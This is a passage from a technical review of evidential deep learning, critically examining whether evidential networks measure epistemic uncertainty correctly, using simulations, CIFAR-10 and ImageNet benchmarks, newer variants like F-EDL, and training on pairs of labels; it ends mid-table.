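Shen and colleagues go further and argue that, for outer losses, the learned distribution differs from the reference for every λ. This is strictly true, but the difference can be tiny. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, λ = 0.01 gives approximately Beta(51, 51), which has a standard deviation of 0.049, compared with 0.050 for the reference. The main problem is that no single λ suits every input.

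### A curve with known probabilities

Jürgens and colleagues tested this on a problem with one input and two classes. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class is 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 at x = 0.25 and falls back to 0.5. The labels are so noisy that estimating this curve precisely takes many examples. There are no training data between 0.5 and 1, where the true probability dips to 0.1.

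Jürgens and colleagues drew 100 training sets at each of three sizes, 100, 500 and 1,000, and trained a small first-order network with two hidden layers on each set for 5,000 epochs. At each size, the distribution of the 100 networks' predictions approximates the reference distribution. The evidential networks had the same hidden layers but two outputs, the parameters of a Beta distribution. They were trained with inner and outer versions of the log loss, each with no penalty and with an entropy penalty of weight 0.01.

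At all three sizes, the outer loss without a penalty gave 95% intervals so narrow that the network was nearly certain at every input. The penalty widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there were no data. The inner loss gave wider intervals in the run shown, but these also differed from the reference, and another run on the same data could give very different intervals.

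The formula for the best report under an outer loss explains why the penalised intervals could not follow the sample size. With λ = 0.01, the two parameters should add up to 102 at every input in the training range, as if the network had been trained on 100 labels there. The number of labels that effectively inform a prediction at one input depends on how flexible the network is. In linear regression with p coefficients, a fitted value is on average as precise as a mean of N/p outcomes. If the network behaved like such a model with five coefficients, its predictions would be as precise as a mean of about 20 outcomes with the smallest training set, 100 with the middle one and 200 with the largest. A λ of 0.01 would then be right only for the middle training set.

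Jürgens and colleagues also measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They computed it at 100 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, half of them outside the training data, for penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The distance was fairly high both inside and outside the data, and changing the weight by orders of magnitude changed the pattern little.

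This measure is less informative than the intervals because it mixes errors of width with errors of position. The reference is centred on the average prediction over many training sets, while a single network's report is centred on the prediction it learned from its own training set, so even a report with the right width is usually off-centre. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, a report with exactly the right width has an average distance of about 0.040 from the reference. A report of complete certainty and a report twice as wide as it should be both have an average distance of about 0.056. Because the distance differs so little between the right width and these errors, it would also change little with λ.

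In a further experiment, they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 epochs, varying only the starting weights. With the unpenalised outer loss, the average Beta parameters were still growing when training ended, and the penalty made them grow much more slowly. With the unpenalised inner loss, the parameters varied widely from run to run, as they did in regression, and the penalty greatly reduced this variation. The penalty therefore stabilises training, but it does not guarantee that the uncertainty estimates are correct.

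A regression version of the experiment used the noisy cubic curve on which Meinert and colleagues had tested deep evidential regression. The evidential networks' average predictions were very close to the reference's, but their epistemic uncertainty was not. Under the outer loss, the distribution over the mean shrank towards a single point, and an entropy penalty of weight 0.01 did not bring it closer to the reference.

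### The coin table of Bengs and colleagues

Bengs and colleagues simulated coin tosses with six penalty weights, and entropy mostly fell as if the penalty applied once to the whole data set. For each weight and number of tosses, they searched mixtures of two Dirichlet distributions for the best report under the squared error, and averaged its entropy over ten runs. The table gives these averages for a fair coin in bits, where 0 is certainty and 9.97 is the uniform distribution. The last two rows are calculations, added for comparison, for a coin that lands heads in exactly half its tosses.

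| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 9.22 | 7.69 | 5.98 | 4.37 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |
| Calculated: λ = 0.1, penalty on every toss | 9.71 | 9.71 | 9.71 | 9.71 | 9.71 |
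| Calculated: Bayes' rule, uniform prior | 9.16 | 7.67 | 6.03 | 4.37 | 2.71 |

In the rows for λ of 0.1 or more, entropy often falls by about 1.66 bits from one column to the next. This is log₂ √10, the drop expected when ten times as much data narrows a distribution by the usual factor of √10. A single penalty makes the best distribution approximately Gaussian with variance λ/(2N). For 100 tosses and λ = 0.1, its entropy is 6.53 bits, as reported.

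Most of the entries that don't fit this pattern vary widely between runs, which suggests that the search sometimes missed the minimum. The row for λ = 0.00001 fits neither kind of penalty. A single penalty would give about 1.5 bits after ten tosses, and a penalty on every toss would give about 3.2 bits at every sample size, but the table has zero.

The appendix repeats the simulation with three classes, with similar results. With equal probabilities and λ = 10, the entropy falls from 6.91 bits after 1,000 observations to 3.62 after 10,000. Because two probabilities can now vary freely, the entropy should fall by about 3.32 bits under a single penalty, and it falls by 3.29.

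The table therefore cannot support two of the conclusions that Bengs and colleagues draw from it. They cite the zeros at small λ as support for their claim that a weak penalty leaves the forecaster certain, but that row does not match the minimum of either loss. They also correctly point out that for large λ the best distribution is still far from certainty after 100,000 tosses, but its entropy is still falling at the normal rate and would keep falling with more tosses. They conclude that uncertainty does not decrease with sample size, which is true of the loss in their formula but not of the numbers in their table.

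The paper's observation that the entropies for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 5% of the time are nearly the same does hold. With λ = 0.1, for example, they are 4.87 and 4.85 bits after 1,000 tosses. They should differ, because the same number of tosses determines the probability of a strongly biased coin more precisely. Bayes' rule gives 6.03 bits for the fair coin and about 4.83 for the biased one. In the row with λ = 0.5, the distribution is therefore almost exactly right for the fair coin but about twice as wide as it should be for the biased one. With λ = 0.1, it is right for the biased coin but too narrow for the fair one. So under the squared error, even a single penalty for the whole data set needs a weight that depends on the probability the forecaster is trying to learn. Under the log loss, such a penalty gives Bayes' rule for every coin when λ = 1.

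### Does the uncertainty shrink as training data grow?

Nobody knows the right amount of epistemic uncertainty for real photographs, but its average over familiar inputs should fall as the training set grows. Shen and colleagues checked this by training evidential classifiers on samples of increasing size and measuring epistemic uncertainty as the average mutual information on a separate test set. Their main experiments covered the 2019 prior network, belief matching, the posterior network and the natural posterior network. Test accuracy rose with more data, so the networks were learning, but their estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. An experiment on two-dimensional Gaussian data gave similar results.

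This is the best evidence that the problem extends beyond small simulations. It includes both kinds of posterior network, which might have been expected to respond to the number of training examples because their formula contains it. It also agrees with the theorem for a perfectly trained network.

A constant value does not show whether the networks' uncertainty is too high or too low. Shen and colleagues stress that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. But with their default λ, each label counts as ten thousand observations, so for a small training set the uncertainty is more likely to be too low. A companion test confirmed that the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changes with λ.

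### Errors that every retrained network shares

The reference distribution also misses bias, which is the distance between the retrained networks' average prediction and the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), two of whom helped develop the distribution, separate bias from the effects of the training data and of random training in *Position*. Those effects make retrained networks disagree, but the networks share the bias, so retraining does not reveal it.

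In their example, the outcome is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise with standard deviation x². Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve oscillates more than seven times, with hardly any noise. Beyond 0.4 it declines smoothly, but the noise is strong. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore be high below 0.4, where the curve is harder to learn, and low above it.

Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble whose members each output a mean and a noise variance. On the left, the networks missed the oscillations because regularisation (measures that limit overfitting) favours smoother curves. They still disagreed little there and greatly overestimated the noise. When a network's mean is wrong, the noise variance that best fits the data is the true variance plus the squared error. At x = 0.2, the true variance is 0.0016. If the prediction there is off by 0.5, the network learns a variance of about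 0.25, nearly all of it from the squared error.

This does not answer the earlier critiques of evidential networks, which Jiménez and colleagues cite with approval. Their objection applies to any method that estimates a second-order distribution without access to the truth. It also limits what a good result against the reference would prove, because a network that matched the reference exactly on this curve would report low epistemic uncertainty where its predictions are worst. A learned dynamics model could have the same problem at a sudden change, such as a foot touching the ground, which a smooth model may blur in the same way each time it is retrained.

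### From small simulations to large networks

These simulations show that minimising an evidential loss does not ensure the right amount of uncertainty, because one clear failure in a simple setting is enough to refute a general claim. They cannot show how large the error is in a particular large network, because that also depends on the network's layers, its training time and how it generalises between inputs. Success in a simulation would be even weaker evidence about other settings, since a network that matched the reference on a curve with one input might still fail on images, where most inputs have no close neighbours in the training data.

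Measuring the reference for a large network is possible in principle but takes a lot of computation. Fresh training sets are rarely available outside a simulation, so the usual substitute is the bootstrap, which creates new training sets by drawing examples at random, with replacement, from the existing one. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a design that separates the effect of the data from that of random training. It trains B networks on the full data set and another B on each of B bootstrapped data sets. Differences among networks trained on the same data set come from training randomness, and differences between the groups' average predictions come mainly from the data. With B = 10, the design needs 110 networks, which is feasible for image classifiers of moderate size but not for the largest models.

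The number of retrained networks also limits which claims a researcher can check. If the predictions are roughly Gaussian, 100 of them determine the standard deviation to within about 7%, which is enough to expose an evidential network whose intervals are several times too narrow. But each end of a 95% interval depends on only two or three of the 100 networks. That many retrainings will probably miss an error that only one training set in a thousand would cause, and a bias that all the networks share never appears in the differences between them.

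## Tests on real data, and why evidential networks can still score well

Evidential networks often score well on real data, and their designers can cite these results in response to these proofs and simulations. However, the tests on real data check whether the reported uncertainty helps with a practical task, and a network can do well on such a task without measuring its epistemic uncertainty.

### What the standard tests measure

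In an OOD detection test, researchers show a trained classifier a mix of held-out images from its own dataset and images from another dataset. They usually report the AUROC of the epistemic uncertainty score.

In selective prediction, a classifier may reject inputs when it is uncertain. Hofman and colleagues raise the share of rejected images from zero towards 100%, record the accuracy on the remaining images, and report the area under this curve. A classifier that is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 if it rejects images at random and 0.98 if it rejects all its errors first. With 75% accuracy, even a perfect ranking gives only 0.97, so the area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones using the uncertainty score.

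In active learning, the network starts with a small labelled set and repeatedly chooses which further examples someone should label. Hofman and colleagues report the test accuracy averaged over all rounds.

All three tests use only the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring every score would leave the results unchanged. Selective prediction also does not use the width of the second-order distribution. For Sensoy's method, Hofman and colleagues rank images by the entropy of the mean prediction, and Shen and colleagues use either that entropy or the largest mean probability. Entropy and largest probability can also be computed from an ordinary softmax classifier's output.

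In active learning, Hofman and colleagues found that choosing examples by total uncertainty usually worked at least as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty, even though epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data should reduce. On one synthetic data set with five classes, a deep ensemble averaged 85.7% accuracy with examples chosen by total uncertainty and 78.3% with examples chosen by epistemic uncertainty. The researchers suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful.

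### High scores on CIFAR-10

Shen and colleagues trained six evidential methods on CIFAR-10 and tested them on four kinds of unfamiliar image: house numbers (SVHN), clothing (FMNIST), photographs of other objects (TinyImageNet), and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the AUROC of mutual information in per cent, where 50 is chance.

| Method | SVHN | FMNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
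| Prior network, 2019 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Posterior network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Natural posterior network | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Sensoy's method | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Fisher-EDL | 91.3 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |

Four of the six methods rank the images well. Belief matching is one of them, even though its loss, according to a theorem by Shen and colleagues, is minimized by giving every familiar input the same total evidence. The more elaborate designs bring no clear benefit. The prior network is the only method here that trains on OOD examples, but it does much worse than belief matching. On at least some of the tests, so do both networks that estimate densities.

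The methods differ less in selective classification on CIFAR-10. When predictions were ranked by entropy, the AUROC for finding errors was between 86.0% and 90.4% for all six methods. Ranking by the largest mean probability instead changed each result by at most 0.6 points. The methods in these comparisons that imitate many networks did better overall. No ordinary classifier was included, so the comparisons cannot show what the Dirichlet output adds.

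### Evidential networks as energy-based detectors

Shen and colleagues explain the good OOD scores by comparing evidential networks with an earlier detector by Liu and colleagues. For each input, this detector computes an energy, defined as minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Familiar inputs should have lower energy than unfamiliar ones. If a network uses the exponentiated logits as Dirichlet parameters, its energy is E = −log α₀. The energy is −1.79 for the parameters (4, 1, 1) and −4.09 for (40, 10, 10).

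Liu and colleagues train the classifier with the ordinary log loss plus

τ × [average of max(0, E − m_in)² over training inputs + average of max(0, m_out − E)² over OOD inputs].

Here τ is the weight of the penalty, and m_in and m_out are energy levels. The trainer chooses all three. The first term penalizes familiar inputs whose energy is above m_in, and the second penalizes unfamiliar inputs whose energy is below m_out.

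Training a prior network has almost the same goals. The target parameters add up to K + ν for familiar inputs and K for OOD inputs, where ν is the number of observations that each label counts as. With K = 10 classes and ν = 10,000, these sums correspond to energies of about −9.2 and −2.3. The main difference is that the evidential loss uses a KL divergence to push the network towards these levels, while Liu and colleagues use squared penalties.

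Vacuity is K/α₀, so its logarithm equals the energy plus log K. The two scores therefore rank any set of inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. Energy detects unfamiliar inputs exactly as well as vacuity does, even though it isn't presented as an estimate of how many observations the network has seen. Mutual information can rank inputs somewhat differently because it also depends on the mean prediction.

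Shen and colleagues tested whether the Dirichlet loss itself matters by replacing it with a squared-error objective that encourages the same behaviour without the Dirichlet framework. The networks detected OOD inputs about as well as before, and uncertainty maps for two-dimensional data looked similar. This supports the energy-based explanation, at least for the networks they tested.

### Why a fixed target can leave a useful signal

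Most evidential methods train without OOD examples, so nothing in their loss lowers the evidence for unfamiliar inputs. The evidence for them probably drops because a network must produce large logits to reach a large evidence target, and it learns to do so from features common in the training images. A strange image may contain fewer of these features, or weaker versions of them, which makes its logits smaller and its energy higher.

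To see how large the effect can be, suppose a network with ten classes exponentiates its logits, and a strange image halves the largest logit while leaving the other nine at zero.

| Observations per label, ν | Largest parameter, familiar image | Vacuity | Largest parameter, strange image | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.81 |

With ν = 10,000, the strange image has 92 times the vacuity of the familiar one, but with ν = 10 it has only 1.6 times as much. Real networks also give some familiar images more evidence than others. If that evidence varied by a factor of three, the variation could hide the 1.6-fold difference but not the 92-fold one.

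The fixed target also helps by reducing this variation, because an unfamiliar input is easier to notice when all the familiar ones have nearly the same score.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues fits this account. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the penalty weight λ = 1/ν set to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and averaged the AUROC over the four kinds of unfamiliar image. Smaller weights generally gave better detection. But a smaller weight also makes each label count as more observations, however few similar images the training set contains. Tuning λ for the best AUROC therefore tends to select a network that greatly understates its epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs.

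### Where the ranking fails

Since the loss does not guarantee this signal, a change in the network or the data can remove it. One cause is feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar images to the same features as familiar ones. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with only two features so that they could plot them. The density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions of the plot, as intended, but the network mapped the OOD images to the same region as the CIFAR-10 images, so they received similar evidence.

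Prior networks are trained on OOD examples, so they don't rely on chance, but their performance depends on details of the network's design. Shen and colleagues trained them with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Detection improved when they removed batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of examples. They suggest batch normalisation explains why later papers reported much worse results for prior networks than Malinin and Gales had.

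More classes also make the task harder. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar data set, none of the six methods reached an AUROC of 80% on any of the four kinds of unfamiliar image.

The natural posterior network usually gave SVHN house numbers less mutual information than CIFAR-10 images, the reverse of the intended order, resulting in an AUROC of 17.8%. When Shen and colleagues scored the same Dirichlet distributions by their entropy instead, the AUROC rose to 67.0%. Hofman and colleagues also found a reversed ranking with their own implementation, where the AUROC was 25.6% for CIFAR-100 images and averaged 22.0% for four less similar datasets. Because two groups found the reversal, a simple programming error is less likely to explain it.

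Deliberate attacks are a harder test than unfamiliar photographs. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) tested Dirichlet-based classifiers with small adversarial changes to their inputs. Under attack, the uncertainty estimates did not reliably separate right predictions from wrong ones, altered images from ordinary ones, or OOD images from familiar ones. Training on adversarial images had only a minor effect. Median smoothing, which takes the median output over many noisy copies of the input, helped much more, but it requires many passes through the network instead of one. The results show that a high AUROC on ordinary photographs is no evidence of security against someone who can choose the input. They concern an early generation of networks, so they do not show how well newer variants resist attack.

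### Newer variants

Several newer methods keep the single pass but change the loss or the output. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) compare their method, F-EDL, with three earlier variants, including I-EDL, which Shen and colleagues call Fisher-EDL. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the area under the precision–recall curve for OOD detection, both in per cent. This area also measures ranking, but it depends on the proportion of familiar images in the test as well.

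| Method | Main change | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensoy's method | none | 83.6 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| I-EDL | weights errors using Fisher information | 89.2 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| R-EDL | makes the starting count adjustable and drops the variance term from the loss | 90.1 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| DAEDL | uses the density of the features when predicting | 91.1 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| F-EDL | replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one | 91.2 | 91.2 | 88.4 |

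The earlier results on training losses apply to these methods to different degrees. The unifying theorem of Shen and colleagues does not cover I-EDL. R-EDL removes the variance term from the loss, leaving the squared error of the mean prediction, which does not depend on the amount of evidence. DAEDL uses feature density to lower the evidence where the features are unusual, but, as with posterior networks, the density does not set the right scale of the evidence.

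Yoon and Kim claim that F-EDL's epistemic uncertainty is faithful. The network outputs Dirichlet parameters α, a probability p_k for each class, and a positive number τ, which together define a "flexible Dirichlet" distribution. To draw a probability vector from it, one chooses class k with probability p_k, adds τ to α_k, and draws from the Dirichlet distribution with the new parameters. With α = (1, 1), p = (½, ½) and τ = 20, this gives an equal mixture of Beta(21, 1) and Beta(1, 21). The mixture has peaks at 0 and 1, so it suits a coin that has either two heads or two tails. A single Dirichlet distribution with parameters of at least 1, as in Sensoy's method, cannot have both peaks.

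The loss is the squared error averaged over this distribution, plus the squared distance between p and the label. It has no penalty for excessive evidence, so Bengs and colleagues' argument about unpenalized outer losses applies. If a coin lands heads in half its tosses, the best p is (½, ½). With τ = 1 and α = (6, 6), the flexible distribution is exactly Beta(6, 6), and the average loss is 1.038. With α = (600, 600), the loss is 1.0004, and it keeps falling towards 1 as α grows, however many times the coin was tossed.

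In practice, F-EDL limits the evidence in another way, using spectral normalisation to restrict how quickly the network's outputs can change as its input changes. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that the method still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty. The argument that a loss on single outcomes cannot be strictly proper holds for any output distribution, so it also applies to F-EDL.

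To support the claim of faithfulness, Yoon and Kim trained networks on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The average epistemic uncertainty of F-EDL fell steadily as the training set grew, while Sensoy's method and DAEDL showed no consistent trend. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, but this result does not show that the amount of uncertainty is right. Their score is the variance of the class probabilities, which shrinks as the mean prediction becomes more confident, even if the evidence does not change. For example, with two classes and evidence fixed at 100, moving the mean from 60% to 90% reduces the variance of a Dirichlet distribution by 62%. Better accuracy could therefore explain part of the fall.

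Another of Yoon and Kim's tests uses the wrong criterion for epistemic uncertainty. They train on both clear and ambiguous handwritten digits and want the epistemic uncertainty to be higher for the ambiguous ones. They show a digit that resembles both 7 and 9, for which F-EDL gives a distribution with two peaks. But if people label such digits 7 half the time and 9 half the time, a network trained on many of them should give a narrow distribution around one half. Two peaks would mean that nearly everyone agrees on the label but the network can't determine which label it is. The 2018 prior networks also represented disagreement among labels as lack of knowledge.

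The ranking results for F-EDL are strong, though the flexible distribution may not be the main reason. When Yoon and Kim used clothing images as OOD data for the digit classifier, the area under the precision–recall curve was 92.2% for Sensoy's method and 99.8% for F-EDL. F-EDL still scored 97.9% when they fixed τ at 1 and p at the normalised values of α, which reduces the flexible distribution to an ordinary Dirichlet. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from other changes, such as the loss or the spectral normalisation. An ordinary softmax network also scored well above Sensoy's method on the same test, at 98.1%.

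The baselines may also be weak. Yoon and Kim took their CIFAR-10 baselines from earlier papers. On CIFAR-100, they report 45.9% accuracy for Sensoy's method and 69.4% for F-EDL. Shen and colleagues obtained 62.9% with Sensoy's method on the same dataset, though perhaps with a different network.

### Comparison with ordinary networks and ensembles

The broadest comparison is by Hofman and colleagues, who implemented the methods in a software library called probly and tested 23 of them on selective prediction and OOD detection. The comparison is independent of the evidential methods' designers, although Hüllermeier, a co-author, also co-wrote several of the theoretical critiques.

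They used the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For each, they measured OOD detection on similar ("near") and less similar ("far") images. The near images for ImageNet show objects outside its 1,000 classes, while the far ones include textures and photographs of wild species. The table gives the area under the accuracy–rejection curve for selective prediction and the AUROC for OOD detection, both averaged over three runs.

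| Method | ImageNet: selective | Near OOD | Far OOD | CIFAR-10: selective | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Dropout (100 passes) | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
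| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Sensoy's method | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Natural posterior network | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.888 | 0.256 | 0.220 |

DDU and SNGP are alternatives that also need only one pass through the main network. DDU fits a Gaussian density to the features of each class after training and treats low density as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Both use spectral normalisation to help keep different inputs apart in feature space.

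On ImageNet, both evidential methods do worse than the ordinary network in every column. The posterior network is only slightly better than chance at OOD detection, perhaps because it has to estimate 1,000 class densities in a space of 16 features. Credal methods, which output sets of distributions, include the best OOD detectors in the benchmark.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 is less clear. Sensoy's method detects near OOD images better than dropout or SNGP. On far OOD images it trails the ordinary network by about 0.02, but its result varies by as much between runs. It therefore ranks unfamiliar images reasonably well, as it did in the tests by Shen and colleagues. But these results give no reason to prefer it to the ordinary network, which has the higher average in all three columns.

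Sensoy's method did worse in active learning. The ordinary network averaged 79.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it chose examples at random, while Sensoy's method averaged 62.2% and a deep ensemble 84.3%. On a data set of handwritten letters, Sensoy's method averaged only 17.7%, compared with 93.4% for random choice with the ordinary network. A poor choice of examples cannot explain such a large gap, because by the last round the network had labels for 11,000 of the 16,000 available examples. The network must have largely failed to learn the task. SNGP and DUQ, another single-pass method, failed on the same data set, so the problem is not limited to evidential networks, and the result is weak evidence of how well they rank examples.

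The settings may also have disadvantaged the evidential methods. Hofman and colleagues generally used settings from the original papers. For Sensoy's method, they raised the penalty weight to 1 over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and to 0.01 over five epochs on ImageNet. More tuning might improve the results, since Shen and colleagues found that the penalty weight matters for related losses. The ImageNet networks also started from weights from ordinary training, so the evidential loss influenced only the final 20 epochs.

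The formula used to score uncertainty also matters, even with the same networks and images. Hofman and colleagues tried several formulas for the epistemic uncertainty of a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROC was 90.1% with the entropy formula and 79.9% with one based on whether the members choose the same class. The second figure is below the 86.1% of Sensoy's method, so a benchmark's ranking of methods also depends on which formulas the researchers chose.

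### The case for a useful heuristic

Evidential networks do detect OOD inputs well on CIFAR-10, and a practitioner may not need the score to have a statistical meaning. Shen and colleagues, who call the uncertainty a mirage in their title, accept these networks as efficient tools for OOD detection but dispute that they can reliably measure epistemic uncertainty and separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues similarly defended evidential regression for systems that pass uncertain cases to a person.

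Evidential networks avoid nearly all of the extra computation that an ensemble needs, which is a serious benefit. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a single network and 25 hours to train an ensemble. But an ordinary single network also avoids this extra computation, and its scores in this benchmark were usually better than the evidential network's. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits of a trained network by one fitted number, raised the far OOD result on ImageNet from 0.779 to 0.803 without retraining.

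The defence is therefore strongest when a test on the user's own data shows that the evidential score beats these simple alternatives. F-EDL may be such a case. Its designers report better results than an ordinary softmax network in tests comparing the two, but the probly benchmark does not include it.

Even then, the user has to set the rejection threshold separately for each trained network. With ten classes, the target vacuity for a familiar image under belief matching is 0.09 if λ is 0.01, and 0.01 if λ is 0.001. If two networks trained on the same data with these values of λ reached their targets, a threshold of 0.05 would reject every familiar image for the first network and none for the second.

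## Training on repeated labels or on many models

The proofs against evidential losses assume that training uses one label per input, so the expected loss depends only on the mean of the forecaster's belief. This restriction to the mean does not apply when training uses several outcomes for the same input, or the predictions of many models instead of labels.

### What a second toss adds

Suppose again that one forecaster is sure a coin is fair, and another is sure it has two heads or two tails but thinks these are equally likely. Both give the first toss a 1/2 probability of heads, but they disagree about two tosses of the same coin. The last column gives the forecast of someone who has seen five heads in ten tosses.

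| Result of two tosses | Surely fair | Two heads or two tails | Beta(6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| One head and one tail | 0.5 | 0 | 0.462 |
| Two tails | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.269 |

Each forecaster gives probabilities for the four possible sequences and is scored with the log loss. The first forecaster expects a loss of 1.39 for an honest report, but an infinite loss for giving the second forecaster's report, because that report rules out mixed results. The second expects a loss of 0.69 for an honest report and 1.39 for claiming that the coin is fair. Both therefore expect a strictly lower loss if they report honestly.

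The probability of two heads equals the squared mean of the belief plus its variance, so the variance of Beta(6, 6) is 0.269 − 0.25 = 0.019. A Beta distribution has only two parameters, and its mean and variance determine both. An evidential network that outputs Beta parameters would therefore have a single best report if its loss scored the probability it gives to each pair of labels. But two tosses do not determine a belief of arbitrary shape. A belief that the coin lands heads either about 36% or about 64% of the time, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as Beta(6, 6), and only sequences of four or more tosses can distinguish the two.

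The reduction in expected loss from honest reporting can also be small. A forecaster who believes Beta(6, 6) expects a loss of 1.383 per pair of tosses for reporting it and 1.386 for reporting Beta(600, 600). The two tosses match 53.8% of the time under Beta(6, 6) and 50.0% under Beta(600, 600), and it takes about 700 pairs for this difference to reach twice the standard error.

A network gets its pairs of labels from many different inputs, as if someone tossed each of 700 coins twice. If the forecaster cannot tell the coins apart, the pairs show how much the bias varies from coin to coin. This variation is a different quantity from the Bayesian posterior for one coin or the spread of retrained networks. It is a property of the coins rather than a state of belief, so the forecaster can check a forecast of it against outcomes.

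### Learning from pairs of labels

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to neural networks. It groups the inputs that a network does not distinguish. The network is second-order calibrated if, within each group, its predicted probabilities equal the average of the true probabilities, and its predicted variances and covariances match those of the true probabilities.

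The training method needs two independent labels for each input. The network outputs a probability for every possible pair of labels, so with ten classes it outputs 100 numbers, and the loss is the ordinary log loss on the observed pair. The method needs no Dirichlet distribution and no penalty weight λ to set the amount of evidence. The network's predictions of pairs are calibrated if and only if its mean and covariance are second-order calibrated (Theorem 3.2).

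The title refers to a student who copies from a neighbour. Johnson and colleagues let the network see the first label before it predicts the second, which they call cheating. If the network already gives the true probabilities, the first label does not change its prediction. Otherwise the first label helps, and the size of the change gives the variance of the true probability of label y:

variance = p(y) × [p(y again, after seeing y) − p(y)].

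With the belief Beta(6, 6), the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.538 after one head, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.038 = 0.019. For the coin with either two heads or two tails, the probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

For a calibrated network, this variance equals the average squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities (Theorem 4.2), so at most 5% of the inputs in a group have a true probability more than about 4.5 standard deviations from the prediction. This 4.5-standard-deviation limit is loose because it holds for a distribution of any shape. A variance of 0.0002 gives a limit of about 0.06. A variance of 0.019 gives 0.62, which is uninformative for a prediction of 0.5 because no probability is more than 0.5 away from it.

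Training encourages calibration but does not ensure it. For two classes, Theorem 4.6 replaces the assumption of calibration with a check on held-out inputs that have two labels each. For each input, the check multiplies the two errors, (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), where p is the predicted probability of class 1. The two labels are independent given the input, so the expected product equals the squared difference between p and the unobserved true probability. For example, if p is one half for a coin flip, the product is 0.25 when the two labels match and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages 0 for fair coins and 0.25 for coins with two heads or two tails.

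The procedure divides each product by the predicted variance, or by a chosen minimum ε if the variance is smaller, and computes an upper confidence limit γ for the average of the results. For a new input from the same source, the predicted and true probabilities differ by √(γ × max(variance, ε)/β) or more with probability at most β. This result assumes nothing about the network or the process that generates the labels. However, there is a small chosen probability that the held-out pairs are unrepresentative and γ is too low. In a demonstration, Johnson and colleagues used a million pairs and ε = 0.02². With this ε and γ near 1, a 95% interval extends at least 0.09 on either side of the prediction, even where the network has learned the probability exactly.

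Training on pairs can also help detect errors that every network in an ensemble shares. In a simulation with one input variable, the true probability varied too rapidly in one region for the models to fit. An ensemble gave low uncertainty there, as did a Gaussian process whose assumptions did not match the curve. The network trained on pairs estimated an uncertainty close to its actual error. Sensoy's evidential method gave high uncertainty at another point, even though it fitted the curve well there.

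Johnson and colleagues then used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with at least 50 human labels each. They treated the share of annotators who chose each class as its true probability, which let them compare each method's predicted variance with its actual squared error. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table sums the values over the classes and averages them over eight training runs.

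| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
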